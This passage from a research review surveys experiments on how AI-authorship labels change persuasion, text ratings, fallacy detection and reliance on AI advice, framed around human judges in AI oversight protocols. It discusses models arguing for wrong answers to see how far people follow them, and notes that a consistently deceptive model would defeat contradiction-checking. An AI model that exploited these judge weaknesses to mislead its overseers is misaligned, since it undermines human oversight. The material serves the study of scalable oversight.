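A source label can also describe the AI. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert in their label, and they warn that the results may not hold for plainer or more sceptical labels. Judges in an oversight protocol may well see a sceptical label, such as a warning that the model could be trying to mislead them.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings about political bias. They asked 2,144 Americans to talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. In the stronger version of this warning, they also saw a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam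 Altman, with a politician from that party.

With no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced the effect by 23%. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that AI models can have biases that their developers try to correct. A specific reason to distrust this AI on this question therefore seems to reduce persuasion more than a general caution does. It also had a clearer effect than the plain AI label in the policy experiment.

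People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more instead of disengaging, which could be useful in a judge who is looking for errors. But here the chatbot was arguing for the consensus among academic economists, so the extra resistance left people further from it. Most of the persuasive effect remained despite the stronger warning.

### When people guess the source themselves

People in two experiments had live conversations and were then asked whether they thought their partner was a person or an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to persuade them to choose the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them. The researchers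 told quiz takers only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

Of the quiz takers who had a human partner and guessed whether the partner was human or AI, 157 (49%) correctly guessed human and 161 (51%) guessed AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed their partner's advice or in how many questions they got right. This comparison is useful because the partner was always human while quiz takers' beliefs about the partner varied. But the sample was small, and quiz takers differed so much from one another that the study would probably have missed a difference in compliance of less than about 6 percentage points. Because the researchers did not assign the beliefs, the people who guessed AI may also have differed from the others or seen different messages.

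In the same data, quiz takers' compliance fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers. It did not fall with human persuaders, even among people who believed that their human partner was an AI. Liu, Salvi and colleagues tentatively conclude that people were reacting more to how the AI communicated than to the belief that it was an AI. If so, hiding the label would have a limited effect, since judges would still see the AI's style.

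Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, did find a link between what people believed about their opponent and how persuaded they were. Their 900 participants debated social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against GPT-4 or another person. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing with it more after the debate (95% confidence interval 3% to 83%). This is about 0.32 in log-odds, close to the size of the biases in the earlier examples, though the interval runs from almost zero to 0.61.

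Salvi and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Participants may have found it easier to concede to a machine than to a person, or they may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good. Around three quarters of those who faced GPT-4 identified it as an AI, so people who guessed "AI" had often read different arguments from people who guessed "human". Participants were also defending an assigned side, so they had more reason than a neutral judge to resist their opponent's arguments.

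### Why a change of opinion is not a measure of accuracy

None of these studies can show whether a label helps judges reach the right answer. Most people would accept that there is no agreed answer to whether colleges should pay their athletes, so a reader who moves 10 points towards supporting payment has not become more or less accurate. Tormala similarly told Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that the research with Lu and Duhachek was "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate".

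The conversations about conspiracy theories and economics have better and worse answers, but the AI always argued for the better one, so distrust of arguments labelled as AI-generated can only look harmful and deference to them helpful. If the chatbot had defended the conspiracy theory, the same distrust would have protected people.

Suppose judges accept right advice 73% of the time and wrong advice 27% of the time, and an AI label cuts the first figure to 65%. An experiment in which the AI is always right would record the loss of 8 points and nothing else. But the meaning of that loss depends on what happens to wrong advice:

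- If acceptance of wrong advice falls to 20%, the label has caused a response shift and left sensitivity unchanged.
- If it stays at 27%, judges have become less sensitive, since they now reject more good advice without catching any more errors.
- If it falls to 12%, they have become more sensitive as well as more reluctant.

Gallegos and colleagues' null result has the same limitation. They corrected the errors in every message, so they could have missed a label's effect on how likely people are to accept a bad argument.

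In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz, people who worked alone got 70% of the questions right. Those with Claude as a partner got 82% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 62% for those with human partners. Quiz takers complied with Claude 89% of the time when it was truthful and 46% when it was deceptive, compared with 85% and 35% for human partners. Converting these compliance rates to log-odds, as for Berger and colleagues' data, gives a merits term of about 1.1 for Claude and 1.2 for the humans, and a lean towards the partner's answer of about 0.9 for Claude and 0.6 for the humans. Quiz takers were therefore about equally good at telling right advice from wrong with either partner, but they followed Claude more often whether its advice was right or wrong. This extra lean can't be attributed to a label, because Claude and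 the human partners wrote different messages and nobody randomised what quiz takers believed about their partners.

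## Whether labels change quality ratings and preferences

Developers who train a model on human feedback ask people to rate a text or choose the better of two, and rarely ask whether a text changed anyone's mind. Labels affect these ratings and choices more clearly than they affect opinions, but the size of the effect varies a lot between studies.

### Choosing between two texts

A 1947 book by Raymond Queneau tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the same styles. They asked 556 people which of the two versions better matched the style. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the human and AI labels swapped.

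People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The passages were the same in all three groups, so the 13.7-point gap between correct and swapped labels comes from the labels. Compared with no labels, correct labels lowered the log-odds of choosing GPT-4's passage by 0.30, and swapped labels raised them by 0.26. A constant penalty on whichever passage was labelled as AI-generated would produce roughly this pattern.

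Respect for a famous author may explain some of the effect, because the human label named Queneau and his translator while the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin tested neutrally worded labels only on AI judges.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had found a much larger effect with the same three conditions. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare human and AI versions of rephrased Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The "over 30%" preference for human-labelled text reported in their abstract is a relative increase. In the rephrasing task, for example, 48.8% of workers chose the human text when the texts had no labels and 64.8% chose it when the labels were correct, which is about a third more. When the labels were swapped, 31.6% chose it. The gap between correct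 and swapped labels was 32 to 37 percentage points across the three tasks.

A study from Russia's HSE University, *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), found a much smaller effect. In it, 846 people chose between a human answer and an AI answer to popular online questions, such as what started the Second World War. They chose the human answer 29% of the time without labels and 33% with them, so they still preferred the AI answer about two thirds of the time. The university's news item, *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, nevertheless reports that preferences "shifted significantly toward human-written responses" when people knew the source. If every choice is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.6 to 6.5 points, but the real uncertainty is greater because each person made several choices.

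The table shows how often people chose the AI text in each study.

| Study and task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Change from no labels to correct labels, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin, literary styles | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | −0.30 |
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | −0.66 |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | −0.64 |
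| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | −0.61 |
| *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* | 71% | 67% | Not tested | −0.17 |

The penalty of 0.4 in the earlier example of a debate between a human and an AI is therefore plausible for choices of this kind. The persuasion task is the closest to oversight, since workers had to say which paragraph better supported an argument. But both paragraphs argued for the same claim, so there was no right answer, and the task could not test whether labels make judges less accurate.

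It isn't clear why Zhu and colleagues found such large effects. They accepted workers with approval ratings just above 80% and discarded only responses that took less than 20 seconds, so some workers may have read little more than the label. But the median worker spent about four minutes on each persuasion task. Haverals and Martin's participants took less time with labels, about 90 seconds rather than 116, which suggests that some of them used the label as a shortcut.

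A label that mentions AI can also make people like a text more. Akpinar and colleagues asked readers to choose among three versions of a research abstract: one written by a person, one written by a person and edited with AI, and one written by AI. When readers knew which was which, 55% chose the AI-edited version. When they had to guess, they had no significant preference. Some who preferred the edited version said it was clearer without losing technical depth, so readers may like AI being used for tasks they think it does well.

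### Rating one text at a time

The largest body of evidence on ratings concerns creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants typically read and rated one poem or story after learning that either an AI or a person had written it. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*.

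The researchers spent much of the project trying to get rid of this penalty, or "break" it, as Raj told Dolan (2026) in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. They tested poems and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, and characters who were people, animals, aliens or robots. They had participants read articles about AI's impressive intellectual or emotional abilities. They also gave the AI a name and a gender, which made the penalty larger in one experiment but not in two follow-ups. None of these changes reliably reduced it.

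Participants judged a story described as a collaboration between a person and an AI as harshly as one described as written by an AI alone. They also judged prize-winning stories by human writers more harshly when the researchers labelled them as AI-generated, so the penalty doesn't depend on readers noticing flaws typical of AI writing.

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that telling readers about AI assistance lowered their average ratings of both argumentative essays and stories, especially when the AI had generated new content. Disclosure also often increased disagreement among readers about a text's quality, and it could significantly reduce the share of top-ranked texts that contained AI-generated content.

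Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) present the results of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* as a challenge to this literature. They collected relationship advice from people and from GPT-4, showed it to participants with true or false labels, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. In their first experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 for overall quality and the human advice scored 3.58. GPT-4's advice scored higher under every label, and even with the AI label (3.91) it outscored human advice with the human label (3.64). The label made no statistically significant difference.

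However, the researchers excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they could not correctly recall what they had been told about authorship. In a second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered quality ratings, from 3.91 to 3.60. GPT-4's advice still scored 0.59 points higher than the human advice, a difference nearly twice as large as the label's effect.

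Sears and Weisberg found a similar combination in a study of short stories, described in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Their 1,682 participants rated AI-written stories 6% higher for quality than human-written ones, and liked the AI-written stories most when they wrongly believed a person had written them.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no significant label effect. They showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude and asked for ratings on a 7-point scale. The average rating was 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. But with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for the human-label average minus the AI-label average runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 points. Raj and colleagues' experiments found an average fall of 6.2%, which would be about 0.3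 points here. That is within the interval, so the two results are compatible.

Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story if it had the AI label, but the label had little or no such effect on readers with a high opinion of AI.

These comparisons don't show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *How Do People Regard AI-Created Content?*, tested content made by professionals, an AI, and the two together. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* summarises their results as a human bonus, meaning that people rated content higher when they thought a human expert had made it, but knowing about AI involvement had little effect. Festor and colleagues' first experiment looks more like an AI penalty, since GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 with the human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with the AI label. In Todasco and Cesare's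 study, the unlabelled stories did worst. If the effect is mainly a human bonus, hiding the AI label while still naming human authors would leave most of the effect in place.

### Why ratings fall when opinions barely move

In the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the AI label had no significant effect on how far a message moved people's opinions. The label lowered ratings by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people) in Festor and colleagues' second experiment, and by about 0.15 in their first experiment and in Todasco and Cesare's study. For opinions, the best estimate from the policy experiment is roughly 0.07, but its confidence interval extends to almost 0.2. The effect on opinions is probably smaller than the effect on ratings, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of about 0.15.

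Another possible explanation is that people notice labels more when they see two texts side by side. The gaps look bigger in choice experiments, but this is partly because choice and rating studies use different units. Suppose two people rate equally good texts, one labelled human and one labelled AI, and the labels create a gap of 0.26 standard deviations. The text labelled human would get the higher rating about 57% of the time. If the labels were swapped, the same text would get the higher rating about 43% of the time. That is a change of about 15 points, close to Haverals and Martin's 13.7. Only Zhu and colleagues' results are much larger than the rating studies would predict.

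*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research on a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written content when they believe it is mixed with human content. Labels could therefore have a larger effect when people compare human and AI texts. But the AI label can lower ratings even without a visible mixture. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, each participant saw the same label on every text, and those who saw the AI label gave lower ratings. A direct test would randomly assign people to judge the same texts either singly or in pairs, which none of these studies did.

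#### Taste and correctness

Perhaps the penalty applies to matters of taste and disappears when people can check a text against a standard. One of Queneau's styles, a lipogram that must avoid the letter "e", provides a small test. Queneau's translator followed the rule, but GPT-4 used the letter nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version. When it had the human label, only 6 of 33 did, the reverse of the usual pattern. This suggests that people relied on the rule instead of the label, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance.

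Larger experiments give less support to this explanation. Raj and colleagues asked some of the 3,590 participants in one experiment to judge a story as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence, and the penalty for the AI label was about the same in both groups. Zhu and colleagues' workers had the full news article when they compared summaries, yet the gap between correct and swapped labels was larger than in the other two tasks. Having something to check doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias. It might matter more if people were paid for correct answers, but none of these experiments offered that.

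#### Authenticity and effort

Authenticity is a more promising explanation, at least for creative work. Raj and colleagues found that the AI label made writing seem less authentic, and that this statistically accounted for the lower ratings. Their analyses can't prove that authenticity is the cause, since readers who disliked a story for some other reason may also have called it inauthentic. But it would explain why the remedies failed, since an article about AI's abilities might convince readers that a machine can write well but not that it means what it writes.

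Labels also affect how much effort readers think went into a text. Todasco and Cesare's participants estimated that the same kind of story took 148 minutes to write when it was labelled as human-written and 6 minutes when it was labelled as AI-generated. Among those who saw the AI label, people who thought the story had taken longer to write also enjoyed it more.

Both findings suggest that people who rate a text are partly rating its author. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, the AI label lowered agreement that the author "seems to experience similar emotions" to the person seeking advice, from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on ratings of whether the author seemed to detect those emotions. Someone who doubts that an AI has feelings has good reason to answer the first question differently when the label changes, even though the text is the same.

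People have less opportunity to express such views when they are asked whether colleges should pay their athletes. They can find a message inauthentic and still accept its reasons. This may be the main reason ratings fall more than opinions do, but it doesn't explain every result. Zhu and colleagues asked which paragraph was more readable, and authenticity seems unlikely to affect that judgement.

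People's opinions of a text may also differ from what they do with it. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and showed it to more than 650 people, telling half that an AI wrote it and half that Brown did. Participants rated the story after reading its first half. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* reports that people say they prefer human stories, yet most invested the same time and money in reading this one whichever label they saw. An oversight team that measures only ratings could overestimate how much a label changes the judge's reliance on the text.

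### Whether the penalty is shrinking

Festor and colleagues suggest that their label effects may be weak because people are getting used to AI writing, but the early evidence points the other way. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023) that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on ratings. They withdrew that paper in June 2024, and their larger set of experiments found a penalty that lasted throughout the period they studied. They raise the possibility that people reacted differently once ChatGPT was no longer a novelty.

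Later studies don't show a clear trend. Zhu and colleagues found a large effect with AI texts from August 2024, while the HSE study found a small one in work published in early 2025. Haverals and Martin's result, from an experiment they finished in June 2025, falls between them. But the studies used different tasks, labels and participants, any of which could explain the different results. Measuring a change over time would require repeating the same experiment, with the same texts and labels, every year or so. The AI texts in these studies also came from GPT-4 and other models that are now well out of date.

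As models improve, the bias may become harder to see without getting smaller. Suppose correct labels always lower the log-odds of choosing an AI text over a human one by 0.30, as in Haverals and Martin's experiment. If people choose the AI text 55% of the time without labels, they will choose it 48% of the time with them, so the labels will reverse the majority preference. If the AI text improves until people choose it 71% of the time without labels, they will choose it 64% of the time with them. Most people would then prefer the AI text with or without labels, but the labels would change almost as many choices as before.

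## Whether labels change how well people spot bad reasoning

A few experiments have used texts with a known flaw instead of poems or relationship advice. These experiments can show whether an AI label only makes people judge more harshly (a response shift) or makes them worse at telling good reasoning from bad (a loss of sensitivity).

### Fallacies in news comments

The experiment by Nahar and colleagues is the closest of these to an oversight judge's task. In January 2026 they recruited 505 American adults online and showed each of them 32 news headlines with a reader's comment under each. Half the comments contained a fallacy, an argument that may sound persuasive but doesn't support its conclusion. One of these argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each headline appeared with a fallacious comment for some participants and a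 sound one for others, so differences between topics can't explain the results.

Participants first read that the study was about common errors in reasoning. Four groups then read one more sentence saying that all the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. The fifth group read nothing about authorship. Everyone rated each comment's logic from 1 ("not at all logically accurate") to 5 ("completely logically accurate"), and at the end rated their trust in the commenter, also out of 5.

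| Source label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Fallacious comments scored almost a point higher with the human label than with no label, which shrank the gap between sound and fallacious comments by more than two thirds. The human label seems to have made people less wary.

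Compared with no label, the AI label probably made people slightly worse at telling sound comments from fallacious ones, if it had any effect, which contradicts the idea that it makes them more careful. In the same table, the gap between the scores for sound and fallacious comments was 0.19 points smaller with the AI label than with no label. The paper's test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.33 for that difference, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Fallacious comments also scored slightly higher with the AI label, though this difference was not significant.

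Nahar and colleagues' unlabelled readers rated fallacious comments lower than any other group did, which is puzzling. Readers of Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled policy messages were divided over whether a person or an AI had written them. If Nahar and colleagues' unlabelled readers were similarly divided, and believing in a human author makes people less critical, their ratings should have fallen between those of the human-label and AI-label groups. People may distrust a source that nobody has identified. When participants ranked the five kinds of source by preference, 461 of the 505 put undisclosed authorship last, and many described such sources as suspicious or hard to evaluate. An explicit statement that a person wrote something may therefore reassure readers more than their own guess that a person wrote it.

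People had written all the comments with AI help, so the label "Human with AI assistance" was true. Yet readers who saw it were much worse at telling sound comments from fallacious ones than readers who saw the false label "AI", so truthful labelling can reduce judges' accuracy.

Reversing the word order also made a large difference. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's opinions polished by a machine, and "AI with human assistance" to mean a machine's ideas checked by a person. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports a similar distinction. The AI label lowered belief when readers got no explanation of it or read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not when they read that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. In both studies, people seem to have cared about who was responsible for the ideas.

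### Reading time, confidence and trust

Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first averaged 25 minutes 5 seconds on the study, compared with 28 minutes 17 seconds for everyone else, a difference of about six seconds for each of the 32 comments. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that those participants relied more on mental shortcuts. But people who notice fewer problems may also finish sooner, so the shorter times could be a result of missing the fallacies as well as a cause.

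In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 participants reviewed code that was either labelled as written by a language model or left unlabelled. As the title indicates, reviews of the labelled code took longer but were no closer.

Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, asked 60 translation students to rate and correct two Chinese translations of an English passage, one by a professional and one by GPT-4. An independent translator had found the two broadly comparable in quality. Half the students saw the labels swapped. Students made an average of 7.48 changes to a translation labelled as AI and 6.35 to one labelled as human, and gave the AI-labelled translation 12.35 points out of 15, compared with 13.67 for the human-labelled one. Cao and Zhou describe this as heightened sensitivity to errors, but they counted all changes, not just those that fixed a real mistake, so the students may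 only have been more inclined to find fault.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the human label made people less accurate but barely changed their confidence. Average confidence in ratings of fallacious comments was 3.79 out of 5 with the human label, 3.87 with the AI label and 3.82 with no label. Only the unlabelled group was significantly less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones. An oversight team that gave more weight to confident judges would therefore have done little to correct the loss of accuracy.

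Trust varied more with the labels. Participants trusted a human commenter much more than an AI, but they trusted an AI about as much as an unidentified commenter. This resembles the human bonus in Zhang and Gosline's study of professional and AI content. The result is also consistent with the idea that people check less when they trust the source, although participants rated their trust only after judging all the comments.

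### How much weight the fallacy experiment can bear

The main reason for caution is the size of the effect. On a five-point scale, the human label raised ratings of fallacious comments by 0.95 points, about three times as much as the AI label lowered quality ratings on the five-point scale in Festor and colleagues' second experiment. Nahar and colleagues had chosen their sample to detect a small effect. Unexpectedly large effects often shrink when other researchers try to reproduce them, and nobody appears to have repeated this experiment yet.

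Inattention to the labels does not seem to explain the result. At the end, 82% of participants correctly identified the label they had seen, and the ratings of those 415 people showed almost the same pattern. But some participants may not have believed the labels. Some people in the human-label group suspected that an AI had been involved because the comments seemed too polished, and some in the AI-label group took typing errors as signs of a human author.

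People also don't seem to have simply judged ordinary members of the public more leniently. That should have raised the ratings of sound comments too, which averaged 3.8 and had room to rise.

The task also differed from oversight. Participants earned a flat fee rather than a bonus for accuracy, and they read short comments on fairly neutral topics. Nobody pointed out the fallacies to them, as an opposing debater has an incentive to do, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. The share of flawed comments was higher than people would normally see online, as Nahar and colleagues acknowledge, but it matches the share of wrong advice in consultancy.

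Each participant saw only one label, so the experiment could not test what happens when a judge compares a human's argument with an AI's. The AI-label group more closely resembles judges who know that every argument they read comes from a machine. For such judges, the useful comparison is between the AI-label and unlabelled groups, and the difference between those groups was small.

### False and accurate science posts

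In an experiment in China, an AI label did much more harm. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks* (*Journal of Science Communication*), analysed responses from 433 people who each read eight posts about food safety or disease prevention. GPT-4 had written all the posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random for each participant, carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some posts were wrong, and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5.

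The label lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.71. Without the label, accurate posts scored 0.84 points higher than false ones. With it, people could no longer tell the two apart. False posts scored 0.09 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These averages combine topics on which the notice had very different effects. For someone with average attitudes to AI, it raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.05 points. Given the overall average, the rise for false posts about disease was probably nearer 0.4. Each topic had only two false posts, so something peculiar to one or two of them could have made the effect look larger or smaller than it would be with other posts. Lin and Zhang checked whether some posts were more credible than others overall, but this does not show that the notice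 affected them all equally.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes a factual-sounding rumour more believable, but also as cold and lacking human expertise, which makes a careful explanation less believable. This could explain both parts of the result, but it assumes that the false posts sounded more factual and the accurate ones more explanatory. The experiment did not measure either quality.

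Alternatively, the notice may have led people to pay less attention to the post and rely more on their general opinion of AI. Labelled posts would then get similar scores whether they were true or false, as they did here. If that opinion was fairly favourable, false posts would gain more than accurate posts lost. Lin and Zhang did not record reading times or ask people to find the errors, so their data can't show whether this happened.

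### Why the two experiments might disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. People judged better with Nahar and colleagues' AI label than with the human label, but not better than with no label. Relative to no label, the AI label reduced the gap between good and bad texts from 1.47 to 1.28, while Lin and Zhang's notice reduced it from 0.84 to slightly below zero. Both therefore seem to have made judgment worse, though by very different amounts.

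But "no label" may have meant different things in the two experiments. Nahar and colleagues' unlabelled group saw no mention of authorship, whereas Lin and Zhang's participants saw notices on some posts and may have assumed that a person wrote the rest. If so, Lin and Zhang were in effect comparing AI with an implied human author, and their result contradicts Nahar and colleagues' finding that people judged better with an AI label than with a human one.

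#### Trust in AI

People may check an argument less carefully when they trust its source. The Americans in the fallacy experiment trusted a human commenter more than an AI. Lin and Zhang argue that Chinese audiences view AI more favourably than Western ones do, and their participants averaged only 2.47 out of 5 on a scale of negative attitudes to AI. On this account, each group missed errors from the source it trusted.

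The Chinese data partly support this explanation. For food posts, the notice reduced the gap in credibility between accurate and false posts by about 1.6 points among people with relatively positive attitudes to AI, and by 1.1 among those with relatively negative ones. Even the more sceptical group became much worse at telling the posts apart. Attitudes to AI also made no significant difference to how people responded to the notice on false posts about disease. Being less vigilant would explain why people found false posts more credible, but not why they found accurate ones less credible.

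#### Flaws that readers can and can't see

The flaws also differed. A careful reader can find a fallacy by checking whether a comment's reasons support its conclusion, but usually needs knowledge from outside the post to reject a false claim about how to wash food. People who can't check a claim have more reason to rely on what they think of its source.

This can't be the whole explanation, because labels have had other effects on claims that are hard to check. The AI label on news headlines lowered belief in true and false ones by similar amounts, which is a response shift. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that, in a study of posts with images, labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. False claims with unlabelled, human-made images became more believable. Lin and Zhang found instead that labels increased belief in false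 claims. Their participants' attitudes to AI, the wording of the notice or the choice of posts could explain the difference, and a direct test would need to vary these one at a time.

#### Familiarity with AI

The AI label may matter less to people who use AI in their own work. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), reviewers rated four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four deliberate bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the author appeared to be a junior or a very senior engineer, and whether they appeared to have used AI. Seniority biased the ratings, but AI use did not. Reviewers who see AI-assisted code every day may no longer learn much from the label, while a job title still suggests how good the work will be. However, the result concerns ratings, and a label could change how many bugs reviewers find without changing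 their ratings.

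## When judges defer to the AI

Several studies have measured how far people follow advice from an AI that may be wrong, mostly on questions with right answers. None of them randomised a source label, so they show how much people rely on AI advice but not how much of that reliance comes from knowing that the advice came from an AI.

### Advice from a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which judges knew that the model was usually right. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be right, questioned GPT-3.5, and then revised their estimates. The model had answered three of each person's questions correctly and one incorrectly when the researchers asked it directly. A tutorial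 warned participants that the model sometimes made things up, and suggested restarting the conversation to check whether it gave the same answer twice.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. That was still below the model's own 75%, so they would have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave.

When the model's answer was wrong, people chose the right one in 72 of 192 cases. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers. They therefore accepted roughly 82% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. In the simple model of a verdict used earlier, this corresponds to a merits term of about 0.5 and a lean towards the AI of about 1.0. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, a lean of 1.1 was justified, so these judges deferred about as much as they should have, and their main weakness was in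 telling right answers from wrong ones.

Even the 72 successes overstate people's skill. In 20, the model had earlier got the answer wrong but supported the right one during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that could deceive people consistently.

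The stated probabilities show the same partial caution. People moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. These shifts would take someone who started at 50% to 82% and 69%, respectively.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. They moved towards its preferred answer by 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the others, and were more accurate when the model was wrong. But the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, and the benefit when the model was wrong was found in an unplanned analysis. These participants' probability estimates were also further from the truth on average, probably because they had become less confident in a model that was usually right.

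### When people can look things up

In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues gave judges more time and outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. Everyone earned $17.50 per question, and those who joined later in the study could earn another $15 for each correct answer.

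The suggestions did not help. People who had them got 73% right, compared with 74% for people who did not. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even among those who could earn the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, an AI might state a legal rule correctly but misapply it. Someone who looked up the rule and found it accurate could wrongly take this as support for the AI's conclusion.

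It is also possible that web searches mislead people on the same questions that misled GPT-4. Comparing people who research those questions with and without seeing the AI's answer would test this. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who never saw the answer, but did not assign them at random, and ten is too few to settle the matter.

Those ten people got 73% right, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have moved the scores of both good and bad researchers closer to the AI's own accuracy of 75%. If so, a majority vote among judges would correct few of their shared mistakes.

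### An earlier result that looked more hopeful

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people with an AI assistant could outperform both the assistant alone and themselves without help. Participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about short stories that they had only five minutes to read. With the assistant, they got 75% of the exam questions and 77% of the story questions right, while the model alone got at most 66% and 67%. These results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help.

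Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to see how people had achieved this. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they did not. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded by questioning the assistant closely, longer conversations might have been expected to produce better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may instead have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest.

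A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole exam result. Unaided people got 57% of the exam questions right. With four options per question, that is what they would score if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. The model also got 57% right when the researchers asked it directly. If people had used their own answer whenever they knew it and the model's answer otherwise, they would have scored

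0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which matches their actual score. They could have done this without evaluating a single argument. The calculation assumes that the model was as accurate on the questions people didn't know as on the others, which may be too generous.

The conversation lengths are weaker evidence than they seem, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions. The story questions showed no such pattern, and people may have succeeded on those by asking the assistant for quotations and checking them against the text. But if the explanation is right for the exam questions, the advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

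### Whether people learn from the AI's mistakes

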